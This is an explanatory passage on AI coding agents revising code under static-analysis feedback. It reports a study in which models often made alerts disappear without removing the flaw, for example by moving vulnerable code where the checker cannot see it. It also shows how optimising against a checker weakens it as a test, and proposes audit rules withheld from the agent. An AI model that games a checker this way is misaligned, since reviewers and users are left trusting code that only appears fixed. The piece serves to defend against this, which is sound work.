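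Developers tend to ignore false alarms, which leaves the code intact, but a model that acts on one can break a correct program. The damage may not show until the program is deployed. Copilot runs a project's own tests before it asks for review, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, so it should notice many broken fixes. But if a fix makes a server accept connections only from its own machine, tests run on that machine can still pass.

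The models did not follow every alert. Some RiskyPy tasks require the program to fetch an address the user supplies, which Semgrep flags. DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Because telling the model to put the task first does not work reliably, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. They also suggest making the model either fix each alert or explain why the task requires the flagged code, but they did not test this.

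### Silencing an alert without removing the flaw

A checker can stop raising an alert for several reasons. The table shows four changes to code like the invoice handler, checked with the free version of Semgrep running the invoice rule.

| Change | Alert afterwards | SQL injection afterwards | Page works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a parameterised query | no | no | yes |
| Move lines 7 to 9 into `load_invoice` | no | **yes** | yes |
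| Delete the database query | no | no | **no** |
| Use a parameterised query in a handler that already rejected anything but digits | no | no, and there was none before | yes |

Only the parameterised query in the original handler removes a flaw and keeps the page working. Moving the code leaves the flaw where the free version can't detect it, and a model could move code just to tidy it. The original alert in the last row was false, so removing it could not improve security.

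Lunghi and colleagues tested four checker-guided methods (Steering, Comment and both versions of FDSP) on RiskyPy with three models. In all 12 combinations of method and model, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts increased significantly, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. But the share that worked and were judged secure increased significantly in only two combinations, both with DeepSeek. In eight of the other ten, that share stayed the same or fell.

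With only 73 tasks and an unreliable judge, the experiment could have missed small improvements. For example, FDSP with Semgrep raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs by 9.1 points, which was not statistically significant. But missing small improvements would not explain the size of the gap between the gains with Steering. DeepSeek's share of working programs without alerts rose 47 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%, while its share of working and secure programs rose 12 points.

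Much of the gap probably comes from false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure, so removing those alerts could not make them more secure. In other cases, which Lunghi and colleagues label "Silenced", the alert disappeared but the program remained insecure. Across all three benchmarks, DeepSeek had 28 Silenced cases and made the program secure in 64 others. The larger Qwen model had 20 Silenced cases and made the program secure in 15 others.

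A program with two flaws also counts as silenced if the model fixes the one that caused the alert and leaves the other, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the model hid a flaw. The counts are therefore an upper limit on alerts that disappeared without a real fix.

### Why a target loses value as a test

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and 40 of them are flawed. A checker flags 24 of the flawed programs and none of the sound ones. The model then revises each flagged program until the alert disappears. The table uses these invented numbers to compare two possible outcomes.

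| | Before feedback | All 24 flaws fixed | 12 fixed, 12 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Flawed programs the checker flags | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs that pass | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| Flawed share of those that pass | 21% | 16% | 28% |
| Checker's recall | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The code improves in both cases, but rerunning the checker cannot show which one occurred. Even if every fix is real, the checker missed all 16 remaining flaws the first time, so its 60% recall on ordinary code no longer applies. When the model silences half of the alerts without fixing the flaws, fewer programs are flawed overall, but a program that passes is more likely to be flawed than one that passed before feedback.

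If p is the share of programs that were flawed at first, r the checker's recall and s the share of detected flaws that the model really fixed, then

```
flawed share after feedback = p × (1 − r × s)
```

This assumes that the model fixes only what the checker flags and adds no new flaws. An auditor can't measure s with the checker that guided the fixes, because it raises no alert whether a fix removed the flaw or only hid it from the checker. GitHub's feature for assigned alerts has this weakness. *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (GitHub, 2026) describes rerunning the original analysis to confirm that a fix closes the alert. A passing rerun shows that the change satisfies the rule, but the developer who reviews the pull request still has to determine whether it removed the flaw.

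The same argument applies to graph rules, because a model that revises its code until the rules raise no alerts will still leave the flaws that the rules miss. These measurements don't cover code deliberately written to avoid known rules.

### Separate rules for guidance and audit

An auditor can keep two sets of rules, one for guidance and one for auditing. The model that writes the code receives alerts only from the guidance rules, and the auditor withholds the audit rules from it until the code is finished. Guidance rules should raise few false alarms and flag problems that have clear, local fixes. The auditor should also remove any guidance rules that conflict with what the application has to do. Audit rules can be broader, because someone will check their alerts before changing the code.

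The audit rules should detect some of the same kinds of flaw as the guidance rules, but in a different way. Otherwise nothing checks whether the model fixed a flaw or only silenced the alert. For example, a CodeQL or Joern rule that follows data between functions would catch the SQL injection after it had moved to `load_invoice`.

Using another checker doesn't guarantee independence. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common patterns, including `eval` and unsafe XML parsing, and their alert rates on RiskyPy rose and fell together. CodeQL's extended suite includes every query in the default suite, so only the additional queries provide a new check on code already tested with the default suite. Model-written rules for the specific application could be more useful, provided the coding agent can't read them in the repository.

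Once the auditor returns an alert to the model, the model may revise the code to satisfy the audit rule without fixing the flaw. The auditor therefore needs a separate check to confirm the fix, such as an attack on a running copy (see the previous section). The model should not see that attack before it revises the code, or it may block only the input used in the attack and leave the flaw. The auditor should also run a functional test, so that an application that no longer starts doesn't count as secure.

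An independent test can also find flaws that a fix introduces. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes an example from a public repository owned by the data company Snowflake. On June 18, 2026, a commit co-authored by Copilot Autofix, GitHub's tool for suggesting fixes, introduced an injection flaw. Anyone who opened an issue with a specially written title could run commands on the machine that handled the repository's automated tasks. Wiz, a security company, found the flaw with its own AI agent five days later, and Snowflake fixed it the same day. Wiz was also promoting its product, and one case does not show how often this happens.

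GitHub also offers AI Scan, which uses a model to examine code and can find problems that rules miss, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026). GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) explains that its findings on pull requests can't block the change. AI Scan may provide a useful second opinion on code that Copilot revised to satisfy CodeQL, but its findings need confirmation too.

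An auditor can use the code's history to decide where to look first. Copilot lists its fixes in the pull request summary (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*), and its commits link to a log of the session (GitHub, *Application card*). The auditor can compare the code before and after each alert disappeared to check whether the model made the dangerous operation safe, moved it where the rule doesn't detect it, or removed a feature the application needed.
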